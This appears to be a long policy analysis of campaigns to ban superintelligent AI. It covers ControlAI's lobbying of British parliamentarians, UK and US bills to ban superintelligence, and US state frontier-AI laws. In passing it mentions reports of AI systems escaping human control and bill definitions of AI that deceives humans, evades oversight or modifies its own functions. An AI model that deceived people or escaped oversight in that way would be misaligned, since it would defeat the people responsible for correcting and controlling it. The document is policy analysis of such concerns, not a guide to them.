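Climate research offers the best evidence on whether frightening messages lead to action. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested 11 kinds of message, including one meant to provoke negative emotions about the climate, on 59,440 people in 63 countries. A control group read a literary passage. The researchers measured belief in climate change, support for climate policy, willingness to share information on social media, and performance on a task that took some effort. In that task, participants checked numbers on a screen for a particular pattern, and the researchers paid for a real tree for each page a participant completed.

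The negative message increased sharing by 12.1%, more than any other message, but it appeared to reduce the number of trees that people planted. None of the 11 messages increased tree planting in the main analysis. The best message for belief increased it by only 2.3%, and the best message for policy support increased it by only 2.6%. Neither was the negative message.

Part of the explanation may be tiredness. The messages that reduced tree planting also took the longest to get through, and people who had already spent several minutes on a survey had less patience for a dull task. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time taken, some messages still reduced planting, while five others now increased it. The negative message was not among those five. Fear clearly did not get people to do a tedious task as well as a quick click, though the results do not show that it made them give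 up.

The lesson probably holds for AI, since far more people signed up to PauseAI's campaign in September 2026 than came to its November rally. But climate change is familiar and most participants already believed in it, whereas many people have barely thought about extinction from AI and may learn more from a first warning. Checking numbers for a tree charity is also a poor proxy for political action, because people who refuse a tedious task may still vote.

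### Fatalism, lost trust and party

A message backfires when it leaves people less concerned, less supportive or less trusting than they would have been with no message or a different one. There is little evidence on this, and most of it comes from studies designed to test something else.

Fatalism is a reasonable worry, because the argument for a halt is that the danger is enormous and ordinary safeguards will fail. After reading the Doomsday packet, participants in Hou and colleagues' study had less confidence that testing could make AI safe. MIRI, which already distrusts such tests, might count that as a success, but it would be a setback for a group that wants mandatory testing. Some liberals in the August focus groups similarly doubted that regulation would work, because companies would flout it or officials would enforce it badly. One woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?"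 Roniger's finding that people support regulation more when they believe it can work suggests that a warning should come with a credible remedy. Many people may find a worldwide treaty that depends on China's cooperation less credible than a domestic inspection regime.

None of these experiments tested whether hearing a warning made people trust the campaigners less. The nearest evidence is from the July focus groups, where participants regarded talk of catastrophe as fearmongering until they heard about a real incident. That shows they disbelieved the warnings, but people who dismiss a warning about extinction may still listen to the same speaker on other subjects. MIRI would have good reason to find out whether they do, since it accepted some loss of credibility in order to be blunt.

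The evidence of a partisan reaction is stronger, but it does not show a backfire. The executives' warnings did not move conservatives in the July groups, but Engagious does not report that these conservatives became less worried. After hearing the whole case, they "grudgingly" accepted particular rules but still disliked the idea of more regulation. Some conservative men feared that China would not show restraint if the United States did. Most of those men supported a binding international agreement, which is closer to what halt campaigners want than a purely American law would be. Roniger similarly noted that Republicans already saw a higher risk than others but were less willing to support regulation. Stronger warnings may not increase their support, because they doubt the government's ability to help.

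### What researchers have not tested

**Repeated exposure.** Each of these studies gave people a warning only once, usually for a few minutes, while campaigns repeat their warnings for years. With repetition, small effects might add up until they matter, or people might stop listening. Hou and colleagues raise the first possibility about language in general. Nobody has followed the same people through months of warnings about extinction.

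The studies measured people's views straight after the message, so they don't show whether the effects lasted. The Existential Risk Observatory cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted. If that held for its own participants, their average estimate of the risk, which initially rose by 6.8 points, would have settled about 3.4 points above where it started. A second survey a month later could have tested this at little cost.

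The alarm in Congress after Jacob Coxon's resignation suggests that the speaker matters a great deal, but the experiments cannot confirm this. Engagious replaced three executives with an event rather than another speaker. In the Observatory's study, a CNN clip featuring Stephen Hawking did especially well, but readers disagreed about whether this was due to his fame or to the fluency of another speaker in the clip. To settle this, researchers would have to give the same words to an engineer who has resigned, a chief executive, a priest and a protester, and randomly assign each participant to one version. They could test MIRI's preference for candour in the same way, using a blunt and a cautious version of one argument. They could also measure whether either version makes people warmer towards groups that want only audits, as the radical flank effect would predict.

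Hoes and Gilardi included a petition among the outcomes they measured, but their article concentrates on ratings of risk. Campaign groups are better placed than universities to study action, because they already ask large numbers of people to write letters and come to marches. PauseAI could divide its new supporters at random, send half an appeal about extinction and half an appeal about jobs, and count how many in each group contact a representative. If the rates were 5% and 7%, it would need roughly 2,200 people in each group to be reasonably sure of detecting the difference, and its list is easily large enough. The test would show only what prompts people who are already worried to act, so a group that wanted to learn about everyone else would have to send its appeals to voters who had never signed anything.

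## ControlAI's campaign among British parliamentarians

ControlAI warns legislators individually about extinction from AI and asks each to sign a statement. In Britain it has won the support of more than 125 members of the national and devolved legislatures and written a bill to ban superintelligence, which the government will not back. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has since proposed an international agreement on AI, but nothing in its outline would halt development.

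### From cold email to public signature

ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament when it began in late 2024. Its policy adviser Leticia García Martínez first looked for members with an interest in AI, found this slow, and turned to cold outreach. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) advises campaigners to keep writing to members who do not reply. Nobody got angry at the reminders, and some members were grateful for them.

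Members who agree to meet get a private briefing of about 45 minutes, usually from two people. The staff start with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction and its list of signatories, because a lobbyist has little authority to make such a claim alone. They then explain why developers understand so little of what happens inside their systems, and point out that bridges, medicines and aircraft must pass safety tests before anyone uses them. They also bring press cuttings and a poll that ControlAI ran with YouGov, in which 87% of Britons wanted developers to prove that systems were safe before releasing them. At the end, they ask the member to sign and to suggest a colleague. Staff later ask those who sign to speak publicly and act in Parliament.

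The statement first reports that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". It then praises specialised AI for science and medicine, but warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". Finally, it says that Britain can secure the benefits and limit the risks by keeping its promise "to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

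The text does not mention a ban. García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that ControlAI's staff moved on to the case for prohibition as parliamentarians came to understand the issue. MIRI wants the same prohibition but prefers to say so from the start.

### How many signed

*ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) and the group's other accounts give running totals for Britain.

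| Date | Briefings | Supporters | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-May 2025 | Over 70 members | About a third of those briefed | García Martínez |
| 11 November 2025 | Not given | 90 | ControlAI |
| January 2026 | Not given | Over 110 | Andrea |
| February 2026 | 126 members, and 14 meetings with staff only | Over 100 | García Martínez |
| 5 May 2026 | Over 160 meetings | 125 | *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* |

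Of the 125 signatories, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland. ControlAI says it approached all lawmakers. About 6% of Westminster's 650 MPs and roughly 800 peers signed.

The share is much higher among those who accepted a briefing. It was about one in three in May 2025 and 48.5% a year later, counting only members who did not already support the campaign when they met ControlAI. Dividing 125 supporters by 160 meetings would give 78%, but that would be a mistake, because some meetings were follow-ups and some supporters signed without a briefing. Even if all 160 had been first briefings, a rate of 48.5% would produce only

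160 × 0.485 ≈ 78 signatures.

The other 47 or so signatories, more than a third of the total, were not won over by a briefing. Only five to ten of them signed because of emails from constituents. Many of the rest probably came through colleagues, since García Martínez reports that recruitment became easier after the first 40 or 50 names, when supporters began making introductions.

The briefings also became more successful. About 24 of the first 70 members briefed signed. If the 48.5% rate already applied in February 2026, about 61 of 126 had signed by then. That is 37 more signatures after 56 more briefings, or about two-thirds. Some of the 37 may have been members briefed earlier who changed their minds after a reminder. Still, the rise suggests that members cared about who else had signed.

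The number of supporters who had signed rose by about 11 a month between May and November 2025, but by at most five a month between the end of January and early May 2026. These figures do not support García Martínez's claim in early 2026 that the message was spreading "faster and faster". At the end of July, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) still put the total at more than 125. ControlAI may have run short of parliamentarians who were easy to persuade, or its three or so parliamentary staff may have been busy with legislation.

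### What the signatures are worth

Members who spend 45 minutes hearing about the dangers of AI are likely to be more worried or more curious than those who ignore the email, so the 48.5% rate can't be assumed to hold for Parliament as a whole. Nobody knows how many of those who signed would have reached the same view without ControlAI.

Signing also carries little political risk. It does not commit a member to any vote, Labour members can present it as support for their own government's promise, and peers do not face re-election. The first few signatories took more of a risk. MPs and staff had told ControlAI that nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction", and they were wrong. But ControlAI did not try a version without the word, so the campaign cannot show whether a milder text would have attracted more signatories.

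*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* compares the campaign with eight others in Britain. Its two writers belong to a group that ControlAI staff founded, and acknowledge the conflict of interest. They calculate that ControlAI recruited 94 parliamentarians a year, compared with about 45 for Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, and 87 for the People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on EU membership. They count from December 2024, but García Martínez says that briefings began in September of that year, which would lower ControlAI's rate to 75 a year, still fast for a small group with an unfamiliar cause.

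ControlAI has far less support among MPs than Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, the campaign that led to the Climate Change Act of 2008. The Big Ask had the signatures of 412 MPs, or 64% of the Commons, while ControlAI has about 46, or 7%. ControlAI has also had far less access to ministers than the AI industry. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, ministers held at least 530 recorded meetings about AI with companies and their allies, and about one with ControlAI.

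### What members said persuaded them

ControlAI says the names on the 2023 extinction statement did much to persuade members. They would look through the list and say, "Oh, there's even Bill Gates." ControlAI thus uses the signatures of company heads to argue for banning what those companies are trying to build. Several members also said that technology firms usually lobbied them about the benefits of AI, and that they were glad to hear about the risks.

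Supporters who have publicly explained their views give a wider range of reasons. Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, compared superintelligence with nuclear weapons in a commentary for RUSI, a defence think tank. He argued that the world had avoided nuclear disaster partly by luck, and that the sensible response to superintelligence was to prevent its development outright.

Baroness Berger, a Labour peer who leads the campaign in Parliament, spoke to Ahmed about an "existential threat to humanity" and the previous week's Hugging Face break-in. She also complained that Britain depends entirely on American and Chinese models, and wanted "serious and significant investment in U.K. sovereign AI capabilities". Her two aims are compatible, since a country could ban superintelligence and still build ordinary AI, but they show that a supporter of the campaign may want more AI development in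 Britain.

Among the members who resisted, one trusted company boards to stop anything too dangerous. Others thought control was hopeless because governments had failed even to remove videos of suicides from the internet.

### Debates, an amendment and a bill

Parliament discussed the risk of human extinction from AI in the winter of 2025–26, though ControlAI was not the only group behind this. On 10 December, the MP opening the Commons debate, which PauseAI had helped organise, thanked two of the group's people (Parallel Parliament, 2025). On 8 January, Lord Fairfax, who had secured a debate in the Lords, asked ministers to protect humanity from the risks of superintelligence, "including extinction", and said he feared there might be only five years to do so (Parallel Parliament).

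A second Lords debate, on 29 January, was about an international moratorium. According to Parallel Parliament, one speaker cited the Warnock committee, which proposed limits on embryo research before scientists could exceed them. That is a good precedent for regulating a technology that does not exist yet, although AI developers are competing with foreign rivals worth hundreds of billions of pounds and British embryologists were not.

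Ministers gave cautious replies. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in a written answer on 3 December that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously". In late January the government told the Lords that people still disagreed about what superintelligence was and whether anyone could build it, and that the AI Security Institute would look out for signs of it (Westminster Brief, *Superintelligent AI*). When the MP Iqbal Mohamed asked in May for enforceable international standards against existential risks, Narayan pointed to existing rules on the use of AI and new powers over chatbots (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions Debate*, 2026).

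The campaign's wording first appeared in proposed legislation in March 2026, when Alex Sobel, a Labour MP and ControlAI supporter, tabled an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment, which had 11 co-sponsors from three parties, would let a minister shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. It defines superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability", according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, had used the same words three months earlier, in California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*. The amendment would allow development to continue until something went wrong, so it is not a halt. In July Sobel was still urging the Lords to take it up.

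The bill that Sobel introduced on 8 September would ban the development of superintelligence. ControlAI's draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines superintelligence as AI that could overpower or evade the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police, and so seriously damage national security. Anyone who intentionally or recklessly developed such a system could go to prison for life, and a company could lose 10% of its worldwide turnover. The draft sets no date or condition for lifting the ban.

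The draft also reaches well beyond superintelligence. It would be a crime to deliberately work on making an AI better at hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money or developing weapons without real human direction. It would also be a crime to have AI systems carry out much of AI research themselves. Like the Future of Life Institute's proposed halt to recursive self-improvement, this part of the draft targets an activity rather than a level of intelligence. The drawback is that the law could catch laboratories that don't intend to build a superintelligence.

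### The government's answer

On the day Sobel introduced the bill, the government said a ban was not the "right approach", though it was exploring narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). That month, a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill. Such a bill would meet the campaign's original request if it were binding, but people want one for many reasons. In a Lords debate in June, for example, a speaker called for legislation on behalf of artists, consumers and investors (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

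Burnham became prime minister in the summer. On 22 September, the day before the UN Security Council's session on AI, he said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to broker a global agreement (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). He set out the plan on 30 November before a committee of senior MPs. Its core principle is that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Burnham wants countries to sign a "Manchester Compact". He indicated that these international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

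| Element of the Compact | ControlAI's statement | ControlAI's draft bill | A halt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Not mentioned | Bans AI that could overpower or evade the state | No |
| Disclosure of risks and incidents | Could form part of binding regulation | Makes suppliers of computing power record who uses it and why | No |
| Independent checks | Could form part of binding regulation | Lets inspectors enter premises and test systems | No |
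| Beneficial use | Praises specialised AI | Rules out good intentions as a defence | No |

None of the four elements would stop a company from training a more powerful model. The principle of human control comes closest, because a government that took "always" literally could not allow superintelligence, by which ControlAI means a system that nobody can control. But the outline doesn't name any type of AI that countries would have to ban. The campaign has also asked for binding rules since 2024, and Burnham has postponed them by putting principles first.

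Even this modest agreement may be hard to reach. The Greek news site Enikos, citing Politico, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable among the obstacles.

### How much of this was ControlAI's doing

The evidence that ControlAI influenced the amendment and the bill is about as strong as such evidence gets in politics, because the group helped write the amendment and drafted the bill. Sobel cited the Hugging Face break-in when he announced the bill in July, in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, but he had tabled the amendment four months before the break-in. The break-in may therefore have made the ban seem more urgent to him without giving him the idea.

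The case for crediting ControlAI with the Compact is much weaker. The timing fits, since Sobel's July article called for AI safety to be part of the G20 presidency two months before Burnham promised it. ControlAI had also briefed the prime minister's office by May, but Keir Starmer was still prime minister then. The wording is weak evidence because, although ControlAI's motto is to "keep humanity in control", almost everyone who worries about AI talks about human control.

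Burnham himself cited recent events. He told the MPs that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). He also said there was evidence that AI had assisted a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry the week before, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). ControlAI had by then been briefing parliamentarians for two years, whereas the summer's security incidents and Jacob Coxon's resignation both fell within those recent months. The campaign may have prepared MPs to welcome such a speech, but Burnham probably had enough reason to give it anyway.

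Other countries offer a rough comparison. The outreach analysis argues that ControlAI must have been the main cause of the British signatures, because as of May 2026 no other parliament was known to have so many members who had publicly acknowledged the risk of extinction. Evidence from Canada supports this argument. One ControlAI employee met about 100 lawmakers there in nine months, and parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed. Briefings can evidently put the risk of extinction on a legislature's agenda in a quiet year. But in the United States, ControlAI had briefed only 18 members of Congress and the staff of about 90 offices by May 2026, and Congress still took up the subject after Coxon resigned.

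## The US bill to ban superintelligence and the state laws that passed

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in Washington fifteen days after Alex Sobel introduced ControlAI's bill in London. The act would permanently outlaw superintelligence, pause work on the most advanced models until a new department had written rules for them, and ban any system with certain dangerous abilities, some of which current models already have. Congress has not passed it. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI that require companies to disclose information or undergo audits, but not to stop development.

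### What the bill would do

According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill treats a system as superintelligence if it either outperforms humans in most cognitive domains or tasks, or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Ganglani (2026), in *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a blog post on the bill, points out that a narrow model able to design a pathogen might therefore qualify without being generally intelligent.

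The summary that Sanders and Casar released on 3 September set a lower threshold. It covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. OpenAI released Astra the same day, and its president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, Axios reported. The term usually means AI that equals human reasoning. If Brockman was right, the summary's definition would probably have outlawed Astra, while the later one might not.

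The bill would also ban systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece in a libertarian magazine. The ban would apply even if a company used the system only internally. The traits include being able to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and being able to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also mentions helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

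The pause is a separate measure that would begin immediately and apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. It would end once the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. Because the president would choose the department's head, a president who disliked the pause could hurry out weak rules to end it. Slow hiring, on the other hand, could prolong it for years.

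After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit their plans before starting development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public. The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence.

Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and courts could dissolve companies that broke it. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office compares the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Sobel's British bill has harsher prison terms but would fine companies rather than close them.

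Finally, the new department would have to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence, and the government could use export controls for the same purpose. The American ban would not depend on other countries agreeing. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement.

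### Would the bill ban today's models?

Suppose a developer used 5 × 10^25 operations to train a leading model of late 2026, and that the model can write a convincing fraudulent email and help the developer improve the code that trains its successor.

| Provision | Does it cover this model? |
|---|---|
| Outperforms humans in most domains or tasks | Arguable |
| Could destroy or disempower humanity | Probably not |
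| Can deceive humans | Yes, on a plain reading |
| Can modify its own functions | Depends on what counts as its own |
| Can automate or greatly accelerate AI research | Yes, by the sponsors' account |
| Trained with at least 10^25 operations | Yes, so the pause applies |

The answer in the first row depends on how a regulator counts tasks. Suppose the regulator tests the model on 50 reasoning tasks and 50 tasks of perception and planning, and the model beats people on 45 of the first group and 5 of the second. It has won 50 out of 100, which is not most. If the regulator drops ten of the perception tasks that the model lost, the model has won 50 out of 90 and counts as superintelligent. The sponsors' summary also does not specify whether the model is compared with an average person or an expert. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the AI critic Marcus (2026) called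 the proposal naive about how difficult such benchmarking is.

The precursor traits are easier to apply. A model that writes a fraudulent email can deceive humans, although a lawyer could argue that the person who asked for the email did the deceiving. That argument would not apply to a model that misled its own developer. Rewriting a successor's training code falls under the trait concerning AI research, though it is not quite the same as modifying one's own functions. The sponsors wrote in their September release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. Reason magazine concludes from this that the bill would outlaw systems the leading laboratories have already built.

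That conclusion is probably right. Reason, which quotes the bill, and Roll Call both report that systems with these traits would be illegal, although Stan describes one of the traits, a system's ability to change its own functions, as a warning sign, which sounds milder. Developers might be able to keep a model by removing the forbidden ability under the department's supervision. But it is hard to see how they could remove the ability to deceive, since a model that can write fiction or play poker can also lie.

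A court might read the list more narrowly and require a trait to be advanced enough that it could lead to superintelligence. Few executives would want to rely on that reading, because the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Ganglani's claim that no current AI meets the bill's definition is at best true of superintelligence itself, not of the precursor traits.

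Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. The 10^25 threshold would exempt smaller systems from the pause. The ban on precursor traits threatens ordinary products more than the pause does, and it would remain in force after the department issued its rules, when the pause would end.

### Why the sponsors proposed it

Casar's push for the bill began with the summer's security incidents. On 10 August he led 31 members of Congress in demanding more information from OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in, and 23 in a similar demand to Anthropic, according to his House office's *Press Releases* (2026). On 2 September he complained that neither company had been open enough, and the next day he and Sanders announced the bill. In an interview excerpted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, he said they had made their proposal because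 new reports of AI escaping human control were arriving "almost every few days" while Congress and the president did nothing.

In their first release, the sponsors also quoted commitments by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause development if their systems became too dangerous to operate safely, and argued that none of the companies had taken meaningful steps to honour them. By this argument, the pause would enforce something the industry had already accepted in principle.

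The language moved closer to the campaigners' during September. The release of 3 September warned of "cataclysmic" results and new bioweapons. When Sanders introduced the bill on the 23rd, he said scientists had been clear that AI was "an existential threat to humanity", and the definition of superintelligence now included humanity's destruction as well as its disempowerment. Between those dates, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Sanders spoke at the Future of Life Institute's assembly, but Sanders was already familiar with the idea, having held a forum on the existential threat in April.

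The bill's computing threshold of 10^25 operations is no firmer evidence of the campaigners' influence. PauseAI and StopAI use the same figure, but so does the EU's AI Act, which any congressional aide could have consulted. The sponsors' testimony and the sequence of letters both suggest that the incidents prompted the bill. Campaigners and sympathetic scientists had already put forward a ban as a possible response, and Sanders knew of the idea, since he quoted the 2025 statement in March. Without their efforts, he might well have responded to the same incidents by proposing only a regulator.

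### Supporters and critics

Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thought superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself, thought the current path would most likely lead to existential catastrophe. But he called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future", which is weaker than the bill's permanent ban.

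Some people who share the sponsors' worry did not support the ban. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, said that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously", but that the Alliance favoured "a more measured approach".

Marcus opposed the bill on the day it was announced, when it still used the lower "match or exceed" definition. He argued that a permanent ban by one country would be too broad and would guarantee that the United States fell behind. He also thought the bill concentrated on hypothetical dangers and neglected current ones. But he wanted an AI agency and was open to a temporary pause, perhaps of several years. He recommended wording by Anthony Aguirre, the head of the Future of Life Institute and a leading campaigner for a prohibition. Under that wording, developers could build more capable general systems only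 after showing an independent authority, with high assurance, that they could control them.

In practice, the two approaches differ in who could lift the restriction. Under Aguirre's wording, a company could do so by proving its case to the authority. Under the bill, only a new act of Congress could legalise superintelligence, however strong the evidence of safety became. Marcus thinks Aguirre's wording gives companies an incentive to solve the safety problem. Someone with the high-doom view might answer that it also gives them an incentive to persuade the authority that they have solved it when they haven't.

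ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, rejected the idea altogether. Its president, Daniel Castro, said that more capable AI could speed up medicine and science and lower costs for families, and that banning these advances would be "a profound mistake". This objection is stronger against this bill than against a narrow ban on superintelligence, because the bill's precursor list covers systems that people already use for research.

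### Earlier proposals in Congress

Sanders had already tried a less direct approach in March 2026, when he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on building AI data centres. His Senate office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* calls it "a reasonable pause to the development of AI". That overstates the bill's effect, since companies could have gone on training models in existing data centres. The U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026) records that the bill went to the Commerce Committee on the day Sanders introduced it.

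Other members of Congress had proposed mandatory evaluation instead of a halt. Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the main Senate bill of this kind in September 2025. It covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), ten times the Sanders–Casar threshold.

Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Energy Department would run the evaluations, and developers could not release an advanced system without taking part. The text on Congress.wiki sets a fine of at least $1 million for each day of violation. The programme is partly meant to give Congress data for writing later rules. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) shows that the bill was referred to the Commerce Committee, where only one of the 28 members had cosponsored it.

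The idea of compulsory evaluation has appealed to members of both parties. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, included a similar programme in a much broader AI bill, with loss of control among the dangers to be studied, according to a summary from her Senate office. In the previous Congress, the U.S. Senate bill *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office* proposed placing that office in the Commerce Department. In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan circulated a draft U.S. House bill, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, with a section on governing frontier AI.

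Even after the summer's incidents, some members of Congress preferred voluntary measures. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their ban, Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal standards agency publish guidelines for the safe use of AI agents. Common Dreams noted that companies would be free to ignore the guidelines.

### Prospects after January 2027

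The bill, S. 5493, had little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress of 2026. The news site Forkast reported that it had no cosponsors, but the report came out before the bill was introduced, when it could not yet have had any. Bills that have not passed lapse when a Congress ends, so Sanders will have to reintroduce it in January 2027.

Democrats will then control both houses, which makes hearings and committee votes much easier to get. Passing a law will be harder, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. If all 42 senators and 120 House members whom Amram counted as taking catastrophic risk seriously voted for a ban, it would be 18 votes short in the Senate and 98 short of the 218 needed in the House. Many would not vote for it, since people can take the risk seriously and prefer testing to a ban. President Trump, who opposes such controls, could also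 veto anything that passed.

Progressives also want the next Democratic presidential candidate to commit to the ban, an aim the bill could achieve without coming to a vote. Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, reports that they see the ban as a priority for possible contenders, and quotes Sanders saying that candidates must "start talking about it now".

Casar has also begun to promote a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement (RSI). In November he posted "Ban RSI". In an interview released on the 11th he said a "skinny bill" against it could be a priority for the new Congress and might even win Republican support. The Future of Life Institute and ControlAI had both asked for limits on RSI in September, so he may have taken up their demand. But his post came a day after METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly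 because of AI's help with research, and he could have been reacting to that estimate alone.

A skinny bill would avoid the argument over what counts as superintelligence, but it would need to define "recursive self-improvement". When asked how his ban would work, Casar pointed to the September bill, which uses that term only once and, as Reason notes, never defines it. A law against AI that redesigns itself without human involvement might not affect anyone yet, while a law that copied the bill's wording for a precursor trait, "automate or greatly accelerate", could ban the coding tools that AI companies use every day. Ganglani notes that even software that automatically tunes a model's training settings is a weak form of self-improvement.

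### What the states passed

State legislatures have done more than Congress, though their first major attempt failed. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and be able to shut them down. The bill would have let the state sue over serious harm, but it would also have let development continue. Newsom objected that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how dangerous their uses were.

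A year later Newsom signed a milder bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. That law and its successors require the following:

- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers.
- New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027, makes developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours.
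- Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, adds annual independent audits from 2028.

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) puts the maximum fine for a first violation in New York at $1 million. A company would owe that much for a single day under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. Illinois was the first state to require annual audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

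| Demand | American proposal or law | Legal status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban on superintelligence | Sanders–Casar bill | Not passed |
| Pause on advanced AI | Sanders–Casar bill | Not passed |
| Moratorium on new data centres | Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez bill | Not passed |
| Federal evaluation before release | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Not passed |
| Ability to shut down large models | California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 |
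| Published safety frameworks | California's SB 53; New York's RAISE Act | Law |
| Incident reports | California's SB 53; New York's RAISE Act | Law |
| Whistleblower protection | California's SB 53 | Law |
| Annual independent audits | Illinois's SB 315 | Law; audits begin in 2028 |

The laws overlap with the 2023 pause letter, which called for independent audits and a dedicated regulator as well as a pause. But in all three states, a company could still train a model of any power if it published its framework, reported its incidents and passed its audits.

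### Did calls for a ban help the moderate laws?

Campaigners could still claim some credit for these laws if their demands made disclosure look like a modest compromise, a helpful radical flank effect. Ganglani expects the Sanders–Casar bill to have this effect by marking the extreme end of the debate, so that milder rules seem reasonable.

The bill cannot have influenced the three state laws, because the governors had signed all of them before Sanders and Casar announced it. The Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition in October 2025, three weeks after Newsom signed SB 53 in California. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, but the legislature had passed it in June. The 2025 call could therefore have had much influence only on the Illinois law.

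The 2023 pause letter came before all three laws, but it also came before SB 1047, which failed, so an extreme demand was not enough to carry a moderate bill in 2024. The letter may even have hurt, if the commentary on the 2025 statement is right that the letter gave opponents a way to mock anyone who raised the danger. SB 1047 is a better candidate for the radical flank. Newsom had vetoed that bill, which included shutdown requirements and liability, and SB 53 required much less. In that case, strict regulation made mild regulation look reasonable, and the call for a halt had little to do with it.

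The other reading is that people outside the halt campaigns won the state laws, and for different reasons. Newsom appointed a panel of academics after his veto, and SB 53 drew on its advice about transparency. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, although its CEO, Dario Amodei, rejects a halt. This is strong evidence that the law did not depend on people who want development to stop.

But the coalitions partly overlapped. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047, and Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell publicly supported the bill and later signed the call for a prohibition. These scientists probably helped the moderate laws more by making the danger credible than by making the laws look mild compared with a ban.

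Critics of the federal bill contrasted the ban with their own proposals, but they already held those positions, so their reactions don't show the flank effect at work. Marcus had recommended an AI agency to the Senate in 2023, and Steinhauser had called for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi Jinping the day before Sanders and Casar announced their bill.

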